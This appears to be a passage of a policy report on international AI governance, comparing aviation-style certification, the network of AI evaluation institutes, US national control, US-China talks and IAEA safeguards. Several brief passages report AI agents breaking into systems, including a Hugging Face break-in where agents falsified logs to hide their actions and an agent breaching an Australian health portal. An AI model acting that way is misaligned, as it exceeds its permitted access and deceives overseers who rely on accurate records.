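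Coordination among separate bodies has an equally mixed record. Several organisations have worked to cut greenhouse gases in their own fields, often at the request of the UN climate conference. Trade agreements took decades to merge into the World Trade Organization. Cihon and colleagues also argue that bodies dealing with AI cannot act entirely independently, because a rule on computing power or data would affect almost every use of the technology.

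The World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization may owe their strength to American support rather than to their structure. If the leading AI states do not want to accept limits, neither a central agency nor a network of specialised bodies will persuade them to.

### How specialised bodies can bind

A body without police or courts can still have a strong effect if governments act on its findings. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets minimum standards and audits how well each state supervises aviation, but it does not audit airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's supervision falls short of ICAO standards, and China and the EU have related policies. A country whose airlines want to reach these markets therefore has to meet at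 least some of the standards.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, want to adapt this arrangement to frontier AI. Their scheme would cover everything except systems built under direct state authority for purposes such as defence and intelligence. It would work as follows:

1. The participating states agree on minimum standards and create an International AI Organization.
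2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator applies them to companies.
3. The organisation audits each state's rules and supervision. It certifies the states that pass, and it does not certify companies or models.
4. Certified states ban imports from uncertified ones if the goods contain AI or AI went into their supply chain. They can also refuse to export advanced chips to those states.
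5. After a transition period, the organisation can make such bans a condition of certification. A state that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would then risk its own certificate.

The fifth step deals with a common weakness of sanctions. Each government wants the others to bear the cost of cutting off a trading partner, so often none of them does. Under this scheme the bans would already be in national law, and governments would have to act together to avoid enforcing them.

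The division of labour also means that a state with a leading laboratory does not have to show its secrets to foreign inspectors, because national regulators deal with the companies. A state with few experts could ask the international organisation to monitor companies on its behalf. In a shorter account, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that just a few major players could start the scheme and use trade to draw in the rest.

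Their other two models are shipping and money-laundering control. The International Maritime Organization has no enforcement powers, but ports can detain or turn away ships from states that break its key standards. Its history is discouraging for anyone who wants results quickly, because it opened in 1958, ten years after states agreed on its founding convention, and made its audits compulsory only in 2016. The Financial Action Task Force audits countries' laws against money laundering and checks whether the authorities apply them. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere become more cautious about doing business there.

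Both sides cite aviation as a precedent. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, praises ICAO for replacing a patchwork of national rules with a single global framework. Trager and colleagues stress that much of the improvement in safety comes from national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports. Both descriptions are accurate, because one organisation writes the minimum standards and many others apply or enforce them. The proposed AI organisation would be centralised to a similar degree.

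AI would be harder to police in this way than aviation or shipping. An aircraft has to land and a ship has to enter a port, but people can use an AI model over the internet from anywhere. Customs officers cannot tell whether the maker of a car part used a model from an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues recognise that certified and uncertified digital goods can be hard to tell apart, but think technical markings could help. A ban on chip exports would be easier to enforce than a ban on goods made with AI.

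Auditors who assess states instead of companies could pass a country that has excellent laws but a regulator too weak to apply them. They would therefore need to test how the rules work in practice, as the Financial Action Task Force does. The country under review should not be able to veto the result either. For AI, the article in IPS Journal recommends the approach used under the OECD's convention against bribery, in which a technical body prepares the country assessments and members approve them by "consensus minus one".

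Trade pressure also works best against countries that need the members' markets more than the members need theirs. A government loses little by barring a small country's airlines. If the United States stayed outside the AI scheme, members would have to give up American AI products, which few would find easy.

Klein and Patrick have more general doubts about copying ICAO or the shipping organisation. Only governments are full members of these bodies, while companies dominate AI development. The International Labour Organization offers one way to include companies, because each national delegation to its conference has two government officials, one employers' representative and one workers' representative. Klein and Patrick also think that treaties with near-universal membership are poorly suited to the present rivalry between great powers. A scheme that starts with a few states avoids that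 problem at first, though outsiders may then see it as a trade bloc.

### What the network of national institutes has produced

Frontier AI already has a specialised body of the kind that supporters of distributed governance favour. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They formed it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and held their first joint test of AI models that November.

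In the second exercise, in February 2025, the institutes tested how well models followed safety rules in several languages, because a model that follows a rule in one language may not follow it in another (Australia's Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work.

In July 2025 the network published a third testing exercise, on AI agents. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity as the three problem areas. Three members ran the cybersecurity tests, including the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The aim was to develop common methods for testing agents rather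 than to decide which models were safe.

The members changed the network's name and mandate at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* attributes the change to the growing importance of rigorous assessment. Politics may also have played a part. Earlier that year the Trump administration had removed "safety" from the name of the American institute, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as part of a wider shift away from safety. The United States is the only member missing from the published lists of participants in the network's two 2025 exercises.

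At a meeting in Seoul in 2026, the network presented its first guidance on best practice, written mainly for independent evaluators. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, summarises it. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before choosing benchmarks, and make their settings and scoring comparable with those of others. The guidance also covers how to keep records, find errors and draw out a model's full abilities, since a careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

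Three members published papers alongside it. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it. Canada's institute argued for openness about methods, but would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or get round a model's safeguards. The French institute advised evaluators with limited time and money to start from the decision a test is meant to inform. The network plans to work next on further guidance, particularly on agents.

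The network has produced a respectable amount of technical work for a body about two years old, which supports the claim that small groups can start quickly. By comparison, the UN promised a scientific panel in September 2024 and had a preliminary report in July 2026. But the network's work would not by itself have stopped the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody has to follow its guidance, and most of its institutes cannot demand access to a model. China is not a member, and Kenya is the only African member.

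Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, considers the network one of the most tangible results of the AI summits. She would link it to the UN's Scientific Panel because work on AI safety has gone on largely in isolation. Her examples are the British-funded report on AI safety, the research priorities agreed in Singapore and a planned report from the Global South. Her proposal would give poorer countries more influence over what the institutes measure, without creating a new agency.

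### Two recommendations from 2020

Cihon and colleagues advised that a central institution could be beneficial if it was well designed and covered a coherent set of issues. A badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation, because states might be unable to reform it and it would hinder better efforts. They expected fragmentation to last for the time being, so they also recommended regularly checking whether the existing bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies coordinate and whether they fill gaps on their own initiative. The peer-reviewed version, *Fragmentation and the Future*, applies the same trade-offs to AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and keeps both recommendations.

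Coordination has improved since then. The institutes test models together, the EU's regulator takes part in their work, and the OECD collects company reports under a G7 code. The record on filling gaps is worse. In 2020 Cihon and colleagues wrote that international law did not clearly cover AI-enabled cyberwarfare. Six years later, the 400 scientists were still asking for common containment standards for models with advanced hacking abilities, according to the news site Report, which cited Reuters.

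Governments and the UN responded to the incidents of 2026 through three separate initiatives. The Norwegian-Finnish Call, the Paris declaration and Guterres's request for talks all came within nine weeks that autumn. They may still converge, as the trade agreements did, but that took decades, and developers now release new frontier models every few months. For now, a small foreign ministry has three processes to follow on much the same subject.

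No government has yet tested the advice on central institutions. The institution that the Norwegian and Finnish leaders want to explore would deal only with frontier models, a far more coherent subject than AI as a whole. Its powers, membership and voting rules are still undecided, and Cihon and colleagues thought the outcome would depend on such details.

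## The case for national control and bilateral deals

Supporters of a central agency and supporters of specialised bodies both want states to share some authority over frontier AI. The United States government would rather keep that authority at the national level and deal directly with other governments, above all China's, when it has to.

Outside the European Union, only national governments can force a company to do anything. They can fine it, seize its computers or jail its executives, while an international body has to persuade a government to act. Governments can also move fast, whereas treaties among many states often take years to enter into force. On Monday 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect that Thursday, according to HeadTopics' *Trump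 and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

Two governments could regulate most frontier developers through a bilateral deal, without waiting for the other 191 members of the UN. National control is also more accountable, because voters can remove a government that regulates badly but not an international secretariat. A country that has fallen behind in AI might also use a global agency to slow down the leader.

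### Washington's objections to global governance

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the New Delhi summit in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He wanted rules for each sector and use of AI, mostly made by updating existing ones. He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy, and warned that centralising control in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely.

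His warning about tyranny is his strongest point, and Scher and colleagues concede that it applies to the agency they propose. He also said that the world had abandoned nuclear power as a source of abundance out of fear and should not do the same with AI. This use of nuclear history is less convincing, because the IAEA promotes nuclear energy as well as inspecting it.

Kratsios also said that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, more than three quarters of them outside the United States. This weakens the argument from voters, because those users have no vote on how Washington supervises the developers, although their own governments can regulate how people use AI at home. The argument fails altogether in China, which has no competitive national elections.

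On 12 February, a few days before the speech, the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Assembly had created the Panel without a vote six months earlier, but this time the United States asked for one, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The US representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

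She also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the members had not been selected transparently (Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026)). Fear of such influence is a weak objection to the Panel, which only summarises research and has two American and two Chinese members. It is reasonable when a body can enter a laboratory or order it to stop work. Ukraine complained more specifically that a Russian member had close links to Russian institutions, but it abstained and still supported the Panel's creation.

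In practice, the American refusal has exceptions. The United States belongs to the network of national AI institutes, and its representative at the UN promised support for "like-minded" countries that work together. Brookings notes that the United States also signed the New Delhi summit declaration, along with China, the EU and all the other G7 countries. It had refused to sign the equivalent statement in Paris a year earlier.

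### What Washington does instead

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the federal government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before their release. Participation is voluntary for developers, Newsday (2026) reports. According to an unreviewed summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, the order also provides for classified benchmarks.

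Some secrecy is sensible, since a published test of hacking ability could help hackers. But voters cannot judge a secret review system. In September a coalition asked the administration to publish its review framework. Its letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argues that Congress needs the framework to write rules for frontier AI, and that the public must be able to oversee a government that reviews AI models.

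On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promises to:

- monitor what its models can do during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure they do not hack other systems;
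- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards themselves. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length, including its statement that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law as the technology develops.

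Until then, each company can pick its own auditor, who reports to the company's board, and nobody can punish a company that breaks its commitments. An outside audit is still better than none, particularly after the Hugging Face break-in. The best argument for national control is that governments can compel companies to act, but on safety the US government has so far preferred to ask them.

The American administration has been much firmer about who may have American technology. It blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, even though Britain is a close ally. It lifted the block in October 2026 but could impose another.

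The chip rule of 16 November affects more countries. It requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian company may therefore need Washington's permission to equip its own data centre, while an American competitor in the same country does not. In New Delhi, Kratsios had promised other countries "sovereign" AI on infrastructure that American companies would build and the buyers would own, but under the rule that sovereignty depends on American export policy.

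Control over chips gives Washington less leverage over China than over these smaller buyers. The H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, is the most advanced China can buy under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own. He thought they were many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

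### China's organisation in Shanghai

China presents itself as the champion of global institutions. It voted for the UN Panel and asked that the Panel's core issues include capacity-building, meaning help for countries with few experts and little computing power. It has also founded its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The founding members include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

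The agreement describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote international cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". President Xi Jinping called it an answer to the Global South. António Guterres, who attended the ceremony, said it was a natural development of the governance initiative Xi proposed in 2023, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by the state news agency Xinhua.

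Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars. He called for AI to remain under human control, but objected to stretching the idea of national security in AI and to putting one country's security above other countries'. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) places these objections in the context of American restrictions on chip exports.

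None of WAICO's aims, as Xinhua reports them, would require a Chinese developer to admit an inspector or report an accident. WAICO therefore looks more like a body for spreading access and building consensus than like the IAEA. That may suit governments that want computing help more than safety tests, as many did in their submissions to the Global Dialogue, but it does little for governments that fear losing control of a frontier model. Xinhua's July reports mention a founding agreement and a base in Shanghai, but no budget, director or start date.

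A headquarters in China and a founding membership that includes Russia will also not ease American fears of authoritarian influence. China and the United States use opposite language about global governance, but neither has offered to let an international body check its developers.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

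The US and Chinese governments describe their AI dialogue almost identically, except for the name. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026".

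CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence". Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but it kept using its own. The difference is harmless for now, but the two sides would need a shared definition before they could write rules about either term.

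Bessent set out Washington's aims in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping decisions subject to human judgement, and to warn each other directly of serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), a week later neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would happen after one was sent.

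Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, so some exchange took place within the promised month. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's account mentions no separate session of officials or technical experts. The leaders' conversation, part of a meeting of about an hour, may have been the whole exchange, or officials may have met without publicity.

The one substantive result Bessent reported on his return was that the two presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. But he described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" in one sentence and only "major" military actions or operations in others. The difference matters because a drone choosing a single target might fall under the broad version but outside the narrow one. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)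 reports that Xi made the more general request that both countries guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

### What two capitals can settle between themselves

Military AI is a good subject for a bilateral deal. The UN's Panel and Dialogue are limited to non-military AI, and few countries would allow detailed discussion of their weapons at a large conference. Two governments can also exchange warnings without first agreeing on inspectors, voting rules or a budget.

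Even a warning system takes some preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. Triolo thinks an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

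The White House accord does not provide the first of these steps, because it has companies report problems to their own boards and not to the government. A company may also be slow to discover a problem. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to the Reuters account that VOA cites.

Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a panel that the results of the September summit might be close to the most that the United States and China can agree on. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits.

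A more extensive bilateral deal would still leave out developers in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that a joint pause would gain only a couple of years, so a lasting halt would need more countries to take part.

Other countries also bear risks that the channel does not address. Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. This is better evidence for international governance than the Hugging Face break-in, because the developer was in one country and the victim in another. The September agreement, as both governments published it, provides for warnings only between the United States and China. Australia would have to rely on its alliance with the United States for warnings, and a country without such an alliance would have less assurance of receiving them.

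A bilateral deal could still be the start of an agency, as Scher and colleagues propose. The preparations that Triolo describes would also be useful to a wider body, which would need companies to report incidents and governments to agree on what counts as serious. The coalition of willing countries that Chesterman and Hall want could start work at the same time.

The deal could also become a reason to do nothing more. On the day he met Xi, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A working hotline would make that refusal easier to defend. But when the two presidents met, the hotline still had no public threshold and no named office on either side. They planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

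## How international nuclear control was built and how inspection works

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand the dangerous part of its nuclear industry to an international authority, but the plan was never adopted. Over the next quarter of a century, states agreed to much weaker controls. They first created an agency that promoted nuclear power and carried out some inspections, and then a treaty that obliges most countries to admit the agency's inspectors. Some proposals for AI resemble the 1946 plan more than the system that followed.

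### The plan to own the dangerous activities

Scientists began to press for international control before anyone had tested an atomic bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the idea through the official drafts of the next two years. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, proposed introducing control in stages. Countries would first share basic science, then admit UN inspectors while they exchanged more sensitive knowledge. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

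A group led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted the most detailed plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, for the State Department. The group thought that inspection would not be enough, so they wanted a UN Atomic Development Authority to own and operate all mining, refining and production of the materials that can fuel a bomb. The Authority would also run its own reactors and do research, even on weapons. Countries would keep the less dangerous activities, such as power plants, under its licence and inspection.

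Such a monopoly would make cheating easier to recognise, because any plutonium factory not run by the Authority would be a violation. Where countries may run their own, an inspector who finds one has to work out what its owners intend to do with the plutonium.

The group also planned for the Authority's possible collapse by spreading its plants across countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would then be far behind. It assumed that the Authority could supply power plants with "denatured" material that nobody could use in a bomb, which Zaidi and Dafoe note is impossible. The plan relied more on openness than on penalties, and so, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, it depended on cooperation between Washington and Moscow.

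President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June 1946, as Williams (2005) recounts, Baruch told the delegates that they had "to make a choice between the quick and the dead". He had changed the report in several ways:

- No country could use its Security Council veto to block action on atomic matters.
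- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly an atomic attack.
- A survey of Soviet resources would come first, before the United States revealed anything comparable.
- Private companies, instead of the Authority, would mine and refine the raw materials.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the American order by putting disarmament first. States would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, so the United States would disarm before anyone had tested the controls. Each country would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay. Historians doubt that the Soviet Union expected the United States to accept. In December ten of the Commission's twelve members voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

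### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", because it had more than enough causes. The deepest was a conflict between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to convince the Americans that there was no secret Soviet programme would have exposed the Soviet Union to a rival that already had the bomb.

The order of the steps in Baruch's plan put the Soviets at a further disadvantage. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that they had only two cards to bargain with: the Americans did not know how far Soviet science had progressed or how much uranium the Soviets had. Baruch was asking them to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have walked away after the survey and lost little.

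Neither the Soviet nor the American government wanted an agreement very much. After August 1945, Stalin committed himself to building a bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the project. In Washington, many officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe and expected to keep their monopoly for many years. Bush and his colleague James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

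Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan, though a more accommodating successor to Stalin or an even balance of power might have. They also warn that the plan's failure is a single case. It is better evidence about asking a rival to open up first than about international ownership, which was never tried. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, draw the lesson that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. The same objection applies to the allied AI project that Belfield proposes.

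### The agency came before the treaty

Without an agreement, the number of atomic bombs grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Britain tested its first in 1952. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a smaller scheme in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly. The nuclear powers would donate some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would store it and help other countries use it for electricity, medicine and farming. The scheme left mines and factories under each country's control and let the nuclear powers keep their bombs.

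A conference at UN headquarters approved the IAEA's Statute on 23 October 1956, and the Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957 (IAEA, 2022). Safeguards come only fifth in its list of the agency's functions, after research, the supply of materials and equipment, the exchange of information and the training of scientists. Eisenhower's bank of nuclear material never became important, because supplier countries preferred to deal with their customers directly.

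A country that joined the agency had to accept inspectors only if it wanted the agency's help with a project, or if it bought a reactor from an exporter, such as the United States, that made inspection a condition of sale. The inspectors checked that reactor and its fuel, and had no right to look at anything else the country was doing.

The IAEA had existed for almost thirteen years when the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it most of its present work. States opened the treaty for signature in 1968, and it has been in force since 1970. Its members struck the following bargain:

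- **The five nuclear-weapon states** are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, all of which had tested a device before 1967. They keep their weapons, promise not to help others obtain any, and undertake to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for this.
- **All other members** forgo nuclear weapons and let the IAEA check all their nuclear material.
- **In return**, those members have a right to civil nuclear technology, and the states that possess it are supposed to share it.

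The treaty required far less of the superpowers than the plans of 1946, because neither had to give up a bomb or admit an inspector. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both had an interest in stopping more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty created a permanent inequality between members with nuclear weapons and members without them. At a preparatory conference in 2024, states without nuclear weapons expressed growing frustration at the lack of progress on disarmament, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

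The early IAEA could start work without the treaty partly because it offered technical help, which gave countries that wanted a reactor a reason to accept inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) finds that the agency still uses such help as an incentive to take part. An AI agency that only inspected would need another way to attract members.

### From a declaration to a yearly conclusion

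Safeguards are the IAEA's system of accounting, monitoring and inspection of nuclear material. Their aim is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of material from peaceful uses, in the wording that the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* reproduces. The risk of early detection is also meant to deter governments from trying. In a country without nuclear weapons, the work runs as follows:

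1. The government keeps national accounts of nuclear material. It declares the material to the IAEA, along with the design of the facilities that hold it.
2. Plant operators measure what enters, what leaves and what remains in each part of a facility, and the government reports the results.
3. The IAEA compares these reports with the plant's own records and with reports from other countries that sent or received material.
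4. Inspectors visit. They count and weigh items, measure radiation and take samples for laboratories to analyse.
5. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A broken seal does not prove theft, but inspectors then have to measure the material behind it again.
6. Once a year the agency puts together everything it knows about each country, including satellite images, and reaches a conclusion.

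The steps of inspection depend on one another. If inspectors lose access for a long time, as they did at several Iranian sites after June 2025, they also lose what the IAEA (2026) calls "continuity of knowledge". They can no longer assume that the material is where they last saw it, even if the old records are good.

In 2025 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications and collected nearly 1,000 samples. The agency kept almost 1,400 cameras running, verified more than 24,000 seals and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The visits covered more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to the agency's annual statement, cited in *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* by the Egyptian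 news site Sada El-Balad.

The IAEA is small for the amount of work it does. It had about 275 inspectors around 2020, according to one of its brochures. Inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or roughly 50 days each if their number had not changed much. Verification cost the agency roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget in the early 2020s. Director General Rafael Grossi wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (2022) that the volume of material and the number of facilities were both growing.

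### How much material, and how quickly

Inspectors cannot account for every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA has to decide how much missing material would matter. It measures this in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is the approximate amount of material at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses during manufacture.

The agency also sets a time within which it wants to detect a diversion, based on how long a government would need to turn the material into the core of a weapon. Separated plutonium could be ready within weeks, but plutonium in used reactor fuel first has to be extracted in a chemical plant. Uranium is "highly enriched" if at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction.

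| Material | Significant quantity | Usual goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

At an ordinary power station, the accounting is fairly simple, because the fuel comes in large assemblies with serial numbers and inspectors can count them. It is much harder at a plant that handles material as liquid or powder. There, inspectors calculate the "material unaccounted for":

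*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

If every measurement were perfect and nobody had taken anything, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material would be zero. In practice it almost never is, because some material sticks to pipes and every instrument has a margin of error. Inspectors have to judge whether the difference is larger than these causes would explain.

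Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to extract about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used fuel. If the yearly balance at a plant of that size is accurate to 1 per cent, about what the IAEA expects of such plants, the uncertainty is about 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so enough plutonium for several bombs could be missing without the accounts looking abnormal.

The smallest loss that inspectors could detect reliably is larger still. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation, and inspectors want no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they should raise the alarm only when at least 132 kg (1.65 × 80) seems to be missing. A theft would have a 95 per cent chance of setting off that alarm only if it reached about 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

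Accounting more often, with a balance every month, would reduce the uncertainty to 6.7 kg, because the plant handles about 667 kg in that time. The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect in a single month would be about 22 kg, still nearly three significant quantities. The operator would also have to measure the contents of all the tanks and pipes twelve times a year. The IAEA therefore adds cameras, seals, automatic instruments and, at the largest plants, inspectors who are present whenever the plant is running, so that it can look for the removal of plutonium as well as the gap this would leave in the accounts.

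### What the Additional Protocol added

Even perfect accounts cover only the material that a government has declared. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, explains that safeguards should establish whether a declaration is correct and complete. A government can keep flawless records at every declared plant while building an undeclared one. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had done much the same.

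In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol to deal with undeclared nuclear activities. A country that accepts it must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors may visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with two. They can also wipe surfaces to check for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to remove completely from a building.

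The Protocol is voluntary, even for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Diplomats nevertheless described it as indispensable in the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), because the agency cannot otherwise give credible assurance that a country has no undeclared material. What the IAEA can conclude each year depends largely on whether a country has accepted it. For 2025 the results were:

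| Countries | Number | The IAEA's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Full inspection agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
| Full inspection agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation under way | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| Full inspection agreement without the Protocol | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
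| Outdated agreement for countries with little or no nuclear material | 11 | None |
| Iran | 1 | None on part of its declared material |
| The five nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material inspected at selected sites remained in peaceful use, or they withdrew it as their agreements allow |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | The particular items under inspection remained in peaceful use |

The IAEA therefore gave its strongest assurance to 75 of the 190 countries where it applied safeguards, the same number it reported for 2024. A country's absence from that group doesn't imply wrongdoing, since many countries are waiting for an evaluation to finish and others have hardly any nuclear material. Searching for hidden bomb programmes is only part of the agency's work. In most countries, it vouches only for material that the government has declared.

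The Protocol is spreading slowly. Among countries with full inspection agreements, 137 had it in force at the end of 2024 and 138 a year later. Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026. The outdated agreements are also being replaced slowly. The IAEA's Board replaced the standard text in 2005, but each country has to accept the change itself, and 11 had still not done so twenty years later. A central agency can improve its own methods quickly, but it needs each government's consent to give its inspectors new rights.

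### From the inspector to the Security Council

Inspectors who suspect a violation report it to the Director General, who informs the Board of Governors. They cannot announce or punish the violation themselves. According to Wasil and colleagues, the Board has 35 member countries. Thirteen hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's general conference elects the other 22 to two-year terms, taking regional balance into account.

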